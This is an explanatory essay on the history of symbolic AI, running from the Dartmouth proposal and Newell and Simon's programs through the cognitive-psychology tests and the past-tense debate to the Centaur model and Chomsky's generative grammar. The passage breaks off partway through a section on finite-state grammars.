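# Symbolic AI, its roots in linguistics and psychology, and how it stopped being what "AI" means

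## What symbolic AI was and what it set out to do

Symbolic artificial intelligence is a family of methods for making computers reason. Its programs store knowledge as explicit symbol structures, such as logical formulas or networks of linked concepts, and work on that knowledge using search and hand-written rules. From the late 1950s to the late 1980s, "artificial intelligence" mostly meant this approach. The field developed in close contact with linguistics, where researchers were describing languages by explicit rules, and with cognitive psychology, where they were describing thought as information processing. Today "artificial intelligence" mostly means statistical learning, in which a model's numerical parameters are set from example data instead of its rules being written by hand. The best-known learned models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by links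 with adjustable weights.

People disagree about why researchers and funders moved away from symbolic AI, and why the name "AI" came to refer to other methods. They disagree partly because "symbolic AI" can mean either a set of programming techniques or a theory of the mind.

### Deriving a grandparent

A program might store two facts, *parent(Ann, Bob)* and *parent(Bob, Cal)*, and one rule: if *parent(X, Y)* and *parent(Y, Z)*, then *grandparent(X, Z)*.

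"Ann", "Bob", "Cal" and "parent" are symbols, patterns in the machine's memory that stand for something. Each fact is a symbol structure, meaning several symbols in a definite arrangement. The order matters, so *parent(Bob, Ann)* would be a different claim. X, Y and Z are slots that any symbol can fill. To apply the rule, the program looks for a fact that fits the first condition, finds *parent(Ann, Bob)*, and puts Ann for X and Bob for Y. The second condition becomes *parent(Bob, Z)*, and the other fact fits it with Cal for Z. Both conditions hold, so the program adds a new structure, *grandparent(Ann, Cal)*, to memory. An if-then rule like this, which a program applies whenever its condition matches what is in memory, is called a production rule.

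Questions that take many steps to answer need search. Suppose a program has to use a parish register to find out whether Ann is an ancestor of someone born ten generations later. It can step from Ann to each of her children, then to each of theirs, and so on. These possible steps form a search tree. If everybody has three children, the tenth level alone holds 3 to the power 10, or 59,049 people. In general, if a tree has B branches at each point, the level at depth D holds B to the power D entries, so adding a little depth can make impractical a program that ran well on a small problem.

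A heuristic is a rule of thumb for skipping branches. The program might follow only those children who carry the descendant's surname. That shortens the search a great deal, but it fails whenever the line runs through a daughter who took another name. Climbing up from the descendant is better still, because everyone has two parents, so the tenth level has at most 1,024 people. Heuristic search can miss an answer, but that risk is accepted so that the search can finish. Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, observed that chess programs of their day sometimes searched trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. They concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence, which lies in knowing enough to avoid searching.

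A statistical model, by contrast, would learn "grandparent" from labelled examples. A researcher labels thousands of pairs of people "grandparent" or "not" and records a few features of each pair as 1 or 0, such as whether one person is at least forty years older than the other and whether they share a surname. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability, usually with the logistic function. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each error to reduce the error. It might produce weights of 3 for the age gap and 2 for the surname, with a constant of −4. A pair with both features then scores 1, which converts to 73%, and a pair with only the age gap scores −1, or 27%.

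This model gives usable guesses about people whose parents nobody recorded, for whom the rule can derive nothing. It will also mistake great-uncles for grandfathers and miss many grandparents on the mother's side. A larger neural network that receives the parent facts themselves can learn to chain two of them and come close to the rule's behaviour, but what it learns is spread across its weights, with no line that corresponds to the rule. A programmer can correct the symbolic program by editing the rule, while correcting the network usually requires more examples. But someone has to think of the rule first, which is easy for grandparents and very hard for recognising a face.

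### The Dartmouth proposal

The name "artificial intelligence" first referred to the goal of simulating intelligence with machines, not to rule-based methods. On 31 August 1955, four researchers proposed a two-month, ten-man study for the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They were John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky, then a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) rested on the conjecture that people could, at least in theory, describe learning and all the other parts of intelligence exactly enough "that a machine can be made to simulate it".

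They proposed seven topics: automatic computers, programming a computer to use a language, "neuron nets", a theory of the size of a calculation, self-improvement, abstractions, and randomness and creativity. The language topic contains an early form of the symbolic idea. The four speculated that much of human thought might consist of "manipulating words according to rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture". They admitted that nobody had formulated this precisely or worked out any examples.

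Under "neuron nets," McCarthy and colleagues asked how an arrangement of hypothetical neurons could form concepts. They could cite a good deal of theoretical and experimental work, including their own. Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets and had written a Princeton thesis on the subject, and Rochester had simulated nerve nets on computers. So in 1955 more work had been done on the ancestor of today's neural networks than on rule-governed reasoning in words, and both counted as artificial intelligence. McCarthy and colleagues also guessed that the main obstacle was the inability to write good enough programs, rather than a lack of machine capacity. That guess was wrong for neural networks, whose breakthrough in 2012 depended on much faster hardware.

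Three decades after the Dartmouth project, McCarthy set out in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) to explain the extent to which it was and wasn't the beginning of AI. He warned that he was working from memory and that the job needed a historian. Newell and Simon instead trace the field's growth as a coherent part of computer science to the mid-1950s, when the notion of a physical symbol system took shape. Dating the field from that idea leaves out neuron nets.

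### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University shared the 1975 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Their award lecture, published in 1976, gives the most exact statement of the hypothesis behind symbolic AI.

A physical symbol system, in their definition, contains physical patterns (symbols) that combine into expressions, and processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions. The system must be capable of designation and interpretation. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The system can interpret an expression if the expression describes a process and the system can carry that process out. In the family example, "Ann" designates whatever record the program reaches through that symbol, and the program interprets the grandparent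 rule when it applies it. The choice of symbol is arbitrary, so the program would work the same way if "G17" replaced "Ann" throughout.

In 1956 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw began programming with lists whose entries were the addresses of other lists. Colleagues kept asking them where the data were. They expected a final list that held the real content, but there were only symbols that led to further symbol structures. McCarthy turned the technique into a programming language, LISP, in 1959–60.

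Newell and Simon hypothesised that physical symbol systems have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They were claiming both that general intelligence requires a physical symbol system and that such a system has the means to produce it. They used "general intelligent action" to mean action with the same scope as human action, in which a system behaves in ways that suit its ends and adapt to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

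Sufficiency means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised further to show general intelligence. Researchers test this by building programs, and Newell and Simon called this work artificial intelligence. One failed program doesn't refute the claim, because another way of organising the symbols might have worked. Only a long run of failures with no sign of progress counts against it.

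Necessity means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. The evidence for this comes from psychology, both experiments on people and programs that model what they do. This claim is far easier to refute, since a single clear case of general intelligence without symbol structures would disprove it. It also matters more for neural networks. A network could be a counterexample even if it runs on a digital computer, which is itself a symbol system. Newell and Simon wrote that their hypothesis goes well beyond the point that a universal machine can carry out any computation someone can specify, because it is a claim about how the intelligent machine is built.

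Newell and Simon insisted that the hypothesis was empirical and might be false. They compared it to the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease, short general statements that tell scientists what to look for. They noted that the germ theory survives even though many diseases are not caused by germs. The comparison is a little generous, because their hypothesis says a symbol system is necessary for intelligence, which allows no exceptions. They also counted the absence of specific rival hypotheses as evidence in their favour. They considered two older schools of psychology, behaviourism and Gestalt, and found them too vague. That passage does not mention neural networks, which had been third on the Dartmouth list twenty years earlier.

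Under a companion hypothesis, symbol systems solve problems by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until one passes the test for a solution. Newell and Simon illustrate this with the equation AX + B = CX + D. A poor program would try numbers for X. A better one compares the equation with the target form, "X = something", and removes the differences by subtracting CX from both sides, then subtracting B, then dividing by A − C. They describe this comparing and reducing of differences as means-ends analysis. In this case it removes all branching from the search tree, but in most problems some branching remains.

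### GOFAI, and using the methods without the theory

In 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland gave the theoretical side of symbolic AI a lasting name, "good old-fashioned AI" or GOFAI. In his book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* he defined it by two claims about people. The first is that we deal with things intelligently because we can think about them reasonably, sometimes unconsciously. The second is that this capacity amounts to a faculty for automatic symbol manipulation inside us. These claims are roughly what the necessity half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis implies for human beings. Haugeland left out of his book anything without psychological ambitions, including commercial expert systems, which are programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions from several hundred or more hand-written rules.

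McCarthy, one of the tradition's founders, was among the first to object. His draft *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987) called the book excellent but its central idea wrong. He saw AI as a branch of computer science, like linear programming (a method for finding the best value of a quantity under constraints). It studied how a machine should decide what to do to reach its goals with limited information and computing power. In his view, AI rested on the theory that computation can produce intelligent behaviour, not on the theory that intelligence is computation. He left it to psychologists and physiologists to find out how far human intelligence works digitally, since hormones, for instance, might act on human thought in an analog way. In his notes for the review, he added that he thought the computational view of human thinking was substantially true, but that AI didn't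 depend on it.

So McCarthy held something close to the sufficiency half but did not make the field depend on the necessity half. A programmer who writes four hundred rules for checking insurance claims is using symbolic methods but needs no opinion about the mind. Boden (2014), in *GOFAI*, separates technological AI, which aims at useful systems, from psychological AI, which aims at explaining minds, and notes that both use the same range of methods. Evidence that people don't think by rules therefore counts against GOFAI but doesn't make the insurance program any less useful.

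The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who criticised the field from outside, described symbolic AI and a rival approach in *Making a Mind versus Modelling the Brain* (1988). In their account, Newell and Simon took an old philosophical view, that the mind mirrors the world's facts and their logical relations, and turned it into an empirical claim and a research programme. The rival intuition was that one should build intelligence by modelling the brain.

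### Centres and dates

Researchers at four universities did much of the work in the 1960s and 1970s, and they disagreed on method. At Carnegie, Newell and Simon studied how people solve problems and wrote programs to imitate them. At Stanford, McCarthy's laboratory used formal logic without much concern for whether people reason that way, while Edward Feigenbaum led the early work on expert systems. At MIT, Minsky and Seymour Papert doubted that any single principle such as logic would cover vision and language, and their students built special solutions for each problem. Edinburgh was the main European centre, strong in logic and in the work that led to the programming language Prolog.

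- 1943: Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts publish a logical model of nerve cells.
- 1955–56: Newell, Simon and Shaw write the Logic Theorist, which proves theorems in logic. The Dartmouth meeting takes place in the summer of 1956.
- 1957–58: Noam Chomsky publishes *Syntactic Structures*, which treats grammar as a system of explicit rules. Frank Rosenblatt introduces the perceptron, an early neural network that learns.
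- 1965: Work starts at Stanford on DENDRAL, which infers the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements.
- 1969: Minsky and Papert publish *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what simple neural networks cannot do.
- 1973: The Lighthill report in Britain gives a harsh account of AI's results. Historians dispute whether the cuts of these years deserve the name "AI winter", a fall in funding and interest.
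- 1980: The computer maker DEC begins using the expert system XCON to configure its machines, and a commercial boom follows.
- 1985–86: Haugeland coins "GOFAI". David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams show how to train networks with several layers by backpropagation, which traces each error back through the weights.
- Late 1980s: The expert-systems market falls and the well-documented AI winter begins.
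- 1990s: Statistical learning displaces hand-written rules in much of speech and language processing. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion with very large searches, a route Newell and Simon had thought unpromising.
- 2012: A neural network, AlexNet, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and large language models become the public face of AI.
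- 2026: "AI" in ordinary use means learned models. Symbolic programs carry on in computer algebra and in proof checkers, which now verify proofs that learned models find.

### What there was to lose

Symbolic AI could lose its lead in performance, its funding and prestige, or its place as the usual meaning of "AI" without losing the others. That list therefore does not necessarily describe a single defeat that happened sometime between 1988 and 2012.

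Symbolic methods never performed best on every task, even during the symbolic period. In 1975, Newell and Simon could name few programs that worked at an expert level, and one of the two best known was Arthur Samuel's checkers player. It searched ahead like other game programs, but it also used statistical learning, adjusting the weights in its scoring of positions by replaying master games.

In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), an interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland estimated that the symbol-manipulation approach dominated AI, cognitive psychology and even linguistics for about a quarter of a century. He chose "old-fashioned" for the name "good old-fashioned AI" because by the mid-1980s that dominance had begun to wane and many younger scientists were moving to connectionism, the view that neural networks explain cognition better than symbols and rules do. If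 Haugeland's memory is right, some of them left the symbolic approach at least 25 years before neural networks' results won over most AI researchers, around 2012.

Haugeland wrote in *Semantic engines* (1981) that the term "AI" was "more specific in its meaning than the words themselves might suggest", because it referred to the symbol-manipulating approach even if other approaches also deserved the name. A generation later, Boden still had to tell readers that using "AI" for GOFAI alone is a mistake. People now tend to make the opposite mistake and leave symbolic methods out. For example, a navigation device that plans a route by heuristic search is using a symbolic method from the 1960s, and it works very well, but hardly anyone calls it AI.

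## Programs compared with human thinking

If intelligence requires a physical symbol system, as Newell and Simon hypothesised, then the human mind must be one. Researchers tested this by writing programs and comparing their behaviour with that of people given the same tasks. The tasks were proving theorems in logic, solving arithmetic puzzles, answering questions about canaries and forming the past tense of English verbs. Researchers could fairly easily get a program to produce roughly the right behaviour, but had much more difficulty showing that people produce it in the same way.

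### An alternative to behaviourism

When George Miller started graduate school at Harvard in the early 1940s, experimental psychology in the United States meant behaviourism. Behaviourists held that psychology should study only behaviour, because nobody can publicly observe mental events. In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003) remembered learning to translate his ideas into their jargon, in which perception became "discrimination" and memory became "learning". A scientist's reputation could depend on doing this well.

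Behaviourists struggled to account for problem solving. They explained behaviour by associations built up from past experience. As Ohlsson (2012) points out in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, this implies that somebody facing an unfamiliar problem can only act at random, like a cat clawing its way out of a box. The Gestalt psychologists, a school from Germany, replied that people and animals sometimes find a new solution without trial and error, by seeing how the parts of the problem fit together. But they couldn't explain how a poor view of a problem turns into a good one. The electronic computer helped because it was plainly a mechanism and yet had internal states. If engineers could describe a machine's memory and feedback scientifically, psychologists could do the same for a person's memory and goals.

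Miller dated the conception of cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychology, linguistics, AI and several other fields, to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium on information theory at MIT. Newell and Simon spoke first, about their "logic machine". Nathaniel Rochester, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, and his IBM colleagues had used the largest computer then available to test Donald Hebb's theory that neurons organise themselves into "cell assemblies". This was an early neural-network experiment, so not all the work presented that day was symbolic. Noam Chomsky presented his rule-based grammar, and Miller spoke about how people get round the limits of short-term memory. He left with a conviction, "more intuitive than rational", that experimental psychology, theoretical linguistics and computer simulation were pieces of a larger whole.

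In 1960 Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram published *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, which proposed a loop of testing and acting to replace the reflex as the basic unit of behaviour. Someone hammering a nail checks whether the head is flush with the wood, hits it if it isn't, checks again, and stops when it is. Each step can contain a smaller loop, such as lifting the hammer and bringing it down. Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *History and core themes*, call the book a turning point in North American psychology. But the book only outlined the idea, and programs had to supply the detail.

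### What the Logic Theorist proved

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon presented their logic machine, the Logic Theorist, as a psychological theory. In their view, explaining a piece of behaviour means specifying a program of elementary information processes that generates it. They held that a program describes an organism's behaviour much as a differential equation describes that of an electrical circuit, and said they were not comparing brains with electronics.

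The program looked for proofs in the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies", starting from the axioms of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. It mostly worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. For example, to prove "p implies p", it first looked for a known theorem that it could turn into this one by substituting other expressions for the variables, and found none. Next it looked for a theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)", since it would then only have to prove A. It found one, but A was just p, which isn't always true and so couldn't be proved. Later it tried to link two theorems in a chain. It already had "p implies (p or p)", so it only needed "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom.

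Newell and colleagues gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter, in order, and let it use each theorem it proved in later proofs. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each and a few in 15 to 45 minutes. They estimated that their best exhaustive method would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in a few minutes. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, the program found a new and better proof of Theorem 2.85. The three men named the program among the authors when they wrote up the proof. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* apparently would not print work that was partly by a machine.

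The psychological evidence came from changing which theorems the program had in memory. With all the earlier theorems, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about 10 seconds. With only the axioms, it failed, but when the researchers added one earlier theorem as a hint, it found a three-step proof in 15 minutes. Extra theorems could also slow it down. It took about 45 minutes to prove Theorem 2.48 with every earlier theorem in memory, but only 15 with the axioms and one well-chosen theorem. Psychologists have seen both effects in people, who also benefit from hints and get stuck in habitual approaches.

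Newell and colleagues had no records of people proving the theorems that their program proved. They had built the program to prove theorems, and they compared it with general findings about how people solve problems. Their main argument was that it worked and that no rival theory had produced anything that did. Thirteen years later, in *Human Problem Solving*, an article drawn from the final chapter of their book of the same name, Simon and Newell conceded that the claim to explain the human process had rested on "slender evidence". They thought the program had established sufficiency, meaning that a system that can only read, write, store, erase and compare patterns can do a task that requires thinking in people. This doesn't show that people do the task that way.

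### The General Problem Solver, step by step

In 1957 the same team began the General Problem Solver (GPS). They wanted to separate the method of solving problems from the facts about any one kind of problem. The method was means-ends analysis, the same process of reducing differences that Newell and Simon later illustrated with an equation. The facts about a task went into a table that listed the actions that could change each kind of difference.

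Suppose GPS has to turn the formula "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". For differences in order, its table lists a rule that turns "A and B" into "B and A", and "A or B" into "B or A". For differences in the connecting word, it lists two rules. One turns "A or B" into "not (not-A and not-B)", or the reverse. The other turns "A implies B" into "not-A or B".

1. GPS compares the two formulas and finds R on the left in one and on the right in the other. It applies the swapping rule and gets "(not-P implies Q) and R".
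2. Now R is in the right place, but the part in brackets has "implies" where the goal has "or". GPS tries the first rule for changing a connecting word. This rule needs an "and" or an "or" to work on, and the part in brackets has neither. To use the rule, GPS would first have to change the connecting word, which is the problem it started with, so it gives up on the rule.
3. It tries the second rule. With not-P in place of A and Q in place of B, the result is "not-not-P or Q", which is the same as "P or Q". The whole formula is now "(P or Q) and R".
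4. The only remaining difference is the order of P and Q. GPS applies the swapping rule inside the brackets, gets "(Q or P) and R", and stops.

The General Problem Solver (GPS) made three changes and one false start, and it never listed all the formulas it could have reached. The instructional page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* describes the program as a theory of human problem solving in the form of a simulation.

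Means-ends analysis failed as a general theory of how people think. Ohlsson cites James Greeno's 1974 study of a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. At one point two people have to go back to the starting bank, which increases the difference from the goal. Greeno found that people worked forward in short runs of correct moves and didn't build up the stack of subgoals that GPS would. GPS also needs a table matching differences to operators, which someone has to write anew for every kind of task, and it isn't clear where a person's table would come from if they had never seen the task before. Simon and Newell came to treat means-ends analysis as one special case among several ways of guiding a search.

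### Thinking aloud

Newell and Simon asked people to talk while they solved problems, to find out what they did between reading a problem and answering it. A researcher transcribed the talk and inferred the information processes behind it. Waterman and Newell, who were trying to automate this work, called the method protocol analysis. Psychologists had good reason to distrust people's theories about their own minds, but Newell and colleagues had already argued that thinking aloud is different, because the person isn't asked for a theory and talking is as much behaviour as circling an answer on a test.

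In their 1972 book, Newell and Simon turned these transcripts into programs. In Ohlsson's description of the method, the researcher first works out which concepts and moves the person is considering. These define a problem space, the set of states of knowledge that the person could pass through on the way to an answer. The researcher then translates each remark into a step, so that the transcript becomes a path through the space. If the person always makes a certain move when certain features are present, the researcher writes a production rule with those features as its condition. The researcher then runs the rules as a program and compares its path with the person's.

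Their best-known example is a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with the hint that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. Trying them all at five a minute would take about seven weeks without a break, but many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less by working on the most tightly constrained column at each step. The rightmost column is 5 + 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries. In the fifth column from the right, O plus E gives O again, so E must be 9, since 0 is already used. The second column from the right adds L to itself plus the carried 1, so R is odd. The leftmost column shows that R is more than 5, and 9 is already used, so R is 7. The remaining digits follow similarly, giving 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

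Simon and Newell reported that everyone who solved the puzzle filled in the digits in roughly the same order. A program that always took the most constrained column first would also follow that order. This match proves little about how people think, because the arithmetic determines most of the order. Any solver that takes one step at a time, has little memory and avoids guessing will fill in the digits in about the same order, however it works internally. Simon and Newell accepted this, writing that a transcript of someone solving such a puzzle reveals a great deal about the structure of the task and only a few basic features of the person.

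Simon and Newell got better evidence from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that players explore one line of moves to some depth, return to the position on the board, and then explore another. A program can search more efficiently by keeping a list of promising positions and jumping between them. Simon and Newell explained that people don't do this because their short-term memory is too small to hold the list. An efficient program without that limit would search differently from the players, so a program that has the limit and matches them is evidence about how people think.

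The method faded from the late 1980s, and Ohlsson, who trained in it, gives practical and scientific reasons. Analysing one person's attempt at one problem could take 10 to 30 hours. The book needed 95 pages for a single 20-minute transcript of the DONALD puzzle, and no journal editor wanted articles like that. Different people also used different strategies, and nobody found a way to combine them, because programs cannot be averaged as reaction times can. Each study therefore showed only how one person had solved one problem. Ohlsson now regards the step-by-step fitting as overfitting, in which the model follows accidents of one person's behaviour that have no wider meaning. He still thinks the central idea, that people solve unfamiliar problems by heuristic search, has survived.

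### Canaries and reaction times

Researchers could also test many people at once to see whether they stored facts the way a program did. Ross Quillian had written a program that stored the meanings of words as a semantic network of linked concepts. To save space, the program stored a general fact only once, with the most general concept it applied to. "Can sing" went with canary, "can fly" with bird and "has skin" with animal. To find out whether a canary has skin, the program had to go up from canary to bird to animal.

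In 1969 Allan Collins and Quillian tested whether people do the same. They timed how long people took to judge sentences true or false by pressing a button, and predicted that each step up the network would add to the time. The results fit the prediction. People took about 1.3 seconds to confirm that a canary can sing, nearly 1.4 for "can fly" and nearly 1.5 for "has skin". They judged sentences about categories faster, but the pattern was the same, from about 1.0 second for "a canary is a canary" to a little over 1.2 for "a canary is an animal". Collins and Quillian estimated that it takes about 75 milliseconds to move up one level and about 225 to look up a property once there.

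This looked like a remarkable success, because a design chosen to save computer memory had predicted differences of less than a tenth of a second in people's response times. But Carol Conrad reported in 1972 that the sentences also differed in how strongly people associate the property with the concept. People describing canaries readily mention singing and hardly ever mention skin. When she controlled for this association, most of the effect of distance in the network disappeared. In 1973 Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith found that people confirm that a dog is an animal faster than that a dog is a mammal, though "mammal" should be nearer to "dog" in the network. People also agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, even though both are one step from "bird" in the network.

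Collins and Elizabeth Loftus responded in 1975 with a looser network, in which links could differ in length and activation spread from a concept along all of them. This version could accommodate the new results, but it ruled out much less, because a modeller could adjust a link's length to match whatever response times were measured.

### Newell's complaint

By 1973 Newell was worried about experimental psychology as a whole, including work he admired. His paper *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* listed 59 phenomena psychologists had discovered and two dozen either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether people process information serially or in parallel. He doubted that thirty more years of such experiments would produce a theory, because each phenomenon had its own small model and nobody had to make the models fit together. He wanted psychologists to build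 complete processing models, and ideally a single program that could do many different experimental tasks.

The simplest way to meet this demand was to fix the machinery and vary only the knowledge. Ohlsson describes this as treating a person's strategies as software and looking for general laws in the cognitive architecture that runs it. Newell proposed a production system as the architecture, meaning a set of production rules that share one working memory. Simon and Newell had noted that most programs stop doing anything useful if one part is disabled, while a production system can grow one rule at a time, as a learner might. They thought production rules resembled the behaviourists' links between stimulus and response, except that a production rule responds to a test on what the system knows. Anderson (1993) credited Newell and Simon with the first coherent programme for analysing problem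 solving, and gave production rules a similar role in his own theory.

Newell worked on Soar from the early 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. His obituary, *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), describes his career as devoted to a single question, the nature of the mind, and Soar was his most complete answer. When Soar's rules don't settle what to do next, it reaches an impasse, sets a subgoal and searches for a way out. It then stores the result as a new rule, so the same situation no longer causes an impasse. Soar learns only in this way, and it predicts that people get faster at a task as they replace search with stored rules.

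John Anderson's ACT-R combines rules with numbers. Each stored fact has a level of activation that rises with use and decays with time. In the simplest version, each past use contributes 1 divided by the square root of the number of seconds since then, and recall time is inversely proportional to the total. If you used one fact once, 4 seconds ago, and another once, 100 seconds ago, their totals are 0.5 and 0.1, so the second takes five times as long to recall. If you had used the second fact five times about 100 seconds ago, you would recall both equally fast. ACT-R, one of the most successful descendants of Newell and Simon's work, therefore relies on quantities that experience adjusts, as statistical learning does.

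Architectures make a match more informative, because the modeller has to keep the same memory and roughly the same timings across tasks. But the modeller usually still writes rules for each task, which leaves plenty of room to make the program fit. Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in 2000 that a good fit is weak support for a theory unless we also know which results the theory could not have fitted and whether those results were plausible to begin with. The match on the DONALD puzzle does badly on this test. Ohlsson adds that the move to architectures, though successful, drew researchers away from the complex problem solving it was meant to explain.

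### Psychologists and the return of neural networks

By the late 1970s researchers had made little progress in getting symbolic models to learn from experience, and the models tended to break when a task changed slightly. Abrahamsen and Bechtel trace the revival of neural networks to a small conference in June 1979 at the University of California, San Diego. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose first degree was in psychology, and the psychologist James Anderson organised it. The hosts, David Rumelhart and Donald Norman, were cognitive psychologists who had spent years building a symbolic model, a semantic network called ELINOR. By January 1982 Rumelhart and his colleague James McClelland had reorganised the old research group to work on "parallel distributed processing", their name for computing with networks. In 1986 the group published two volumes that argued for connectionism and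 included a chapter on backpropagation.

Some of the most important researchers to abandon symbolic modelling had used it in psychology. They wanted a better account of human learning, memory and perception, at a time when neural networks could outperform symbolic programs at few tasks, if any.

### The past tense of English verbs

Children learning English often say "went" at first, then sometimes say "goed", and later return to "went". The usual explanation was that they first memorise words, then discover the rule "add -ed" and apply it too widely. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland showed that a neural network with no such rule could produce a similar pattern.

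Rumelhart and McClelland's network turned the sounds of a verb stem into the sounds of its past tense. It had 460 input units and 460 output units, with an adjustable weight between every input and output, 211,600 in all. They first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, then added 410 more, 334 of them regular. Its performance on the irregular verbs dropped, with errors like those children make, and then recovered. Finally, they tested it on 86 verbs that weren't in the training set. It got about 92% of the phonetic features right for the regular verbs and 84% for the irregular ones.

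Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a very long reply in 1988, in the same journal issue in which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism on general grounds. Their objections were specific:

- The feature scores flattered the network. If one asks for whole words, it failed on about a third of the new regular verbs. For "mail" it produced something like "membled".
- It represented a word as an unordered set of three-sound pieces. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* and *algalgal* are different words, but they break into exactly the same set of pieces, so the network could not tell them apart.
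- It had only sounds to go on. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same but have the past tenses "rang" and "wrung", and a baseball player who hits a fly ball that someone catches "flied out".
- The drop in performance came from the training schedule. The share of regular verbs leapt from 20% to 80% at the moment the errors appeared. In the records of children's speech that Pinker and Prince examined, the share stayed at around half.

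Pinker and Prince proposed that people use a rule for regular verbs and an associative memory, something like a network, for irregular ones. In 1992 Gary Marcus and colleagues checked 11,521 irregular past tenses in the recorded speech of 83 children and found that errors such as "goed" were rare, with a median rate of about 2.5%. This fits the idea that children apply the rule to an irregular verb only when they fail to remember its past tense. Connectionists replied with networks that learned from a gradually growing vocabulary. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman showed in the early 1990s that such networks can make scattered errors on irregular verbs without a sudden change in the training set.

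In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell repeated the test with a modern encoder-decoder network, a type then standard in machine translation. It reads and writes sounds in order, which avoids the *algal* problem. The network learned its training verbs almost perfectly and got about 99% of new regular verbs right. They concluded that it overcame most of the problems Pinker and Prince had raised. In 2019 Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater compared the same kind of network with people's judgements about made-up verbs. They found that its answers changed considerably between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Even when they pooled many runs, it matched people's judgements less well than an older model that used rules with numerical scores.

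I think the original network was a poor model, but that many of the objections to it don't apply to networks in general. A rule and a modern network both get "walked" right, so accuracy no longer distinguishes them. The useful evidence comes from children's errors and from what adults do with made-up verbs.

### Centaur

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* a model called Centaur, which takes the approach of fitting human behaviour about as far as anyone has. They rewrote the records of 160 psychology experiments as text and further trained Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 to predict what each participant did next. More than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices in these experiments, on tasks such as gambling, memory and category learning.

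In all but one of the experiments compared, Centaur was better than the specialist models psychologists had built for each task at predicting the choices of people whose data it was not trained on. On average it gave about 64% probability to the choice a person actually made, against about 57% for the specialist models. It also did well on some experiments that differed from those it was trained on. Centaur is roughly the single program for many experimental tasks that Newell asked for in 1973, but no one wrote a fixed memory or timing into it. Binz and colleagues proposed using it as a guide. In one study of how people choose between products, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple, readable model missed. They used these choices to improve the readable model until it fitted about as well as Centaur.

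The critics accept that Centaur predicts well within its data but dispute that it models cognition. Wei Liu and Nai Ding altered Centaur's input text, in one case replacing the task instructions with an order to always choose the same letter. Centaur largely went on predicting what people had done under the original instructions, which suggests that it was relying on patterns in the record of choices and had not understood the task. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it standard tests of human limits and found it could recall as many as 256 digits after one presentation. People manage about seven, the limit that Miller described at MIT in 1956.

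## Grammar as a theory of mind and as a tool for programs

Psychologists judged symbolic programs by comparing them with people, while linguists supported rule-based methods with formal arguments about what a set of rules can and cannot produce. Noam Chomsky made the central argument in a talk at the 1956 MIT symposium, printed as *Three Models for the Description of Language*. He asked what kind of device could produce all the sentences of English and nothing else. The device has to be finite, since people learn their language from a limited number of sentences, but it must account for the unlimited number of new sentences they can make. Linguists call such a device a generative grammar, a finite set of explicit rules that produces all and only the sentences of a language.

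This appealed to programmers because rules that a linguist has written down can be programmed into a computer. Chomsky was on the staff list of MIT's mechanical translation group, whose 1956 progress report contained a short proof, *On the Limits of Finite-State Description*. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, recall that researchers of the time expected formal grammars to become the basis of translation and question-answering systems. They expected linguists to write the rules, because learning them from data seemed hard or impossible.

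### Nested dependencies

The simplest candidate was a finite-state grammar, a machine with a fixed number of states that prints a word each time it moves from one state to another. *Syntactic Structures* (Chomsky, 1957) gives an example that produces only "the man comes" and "the men come". After "the", the machine prints either "man", entering a state from which only "comes" can follow, or "men", entering a state from which only "come" can follow. The current state is the machine's only record of the sentence so far. With loops, such a machine can produce infinitely many sentences.

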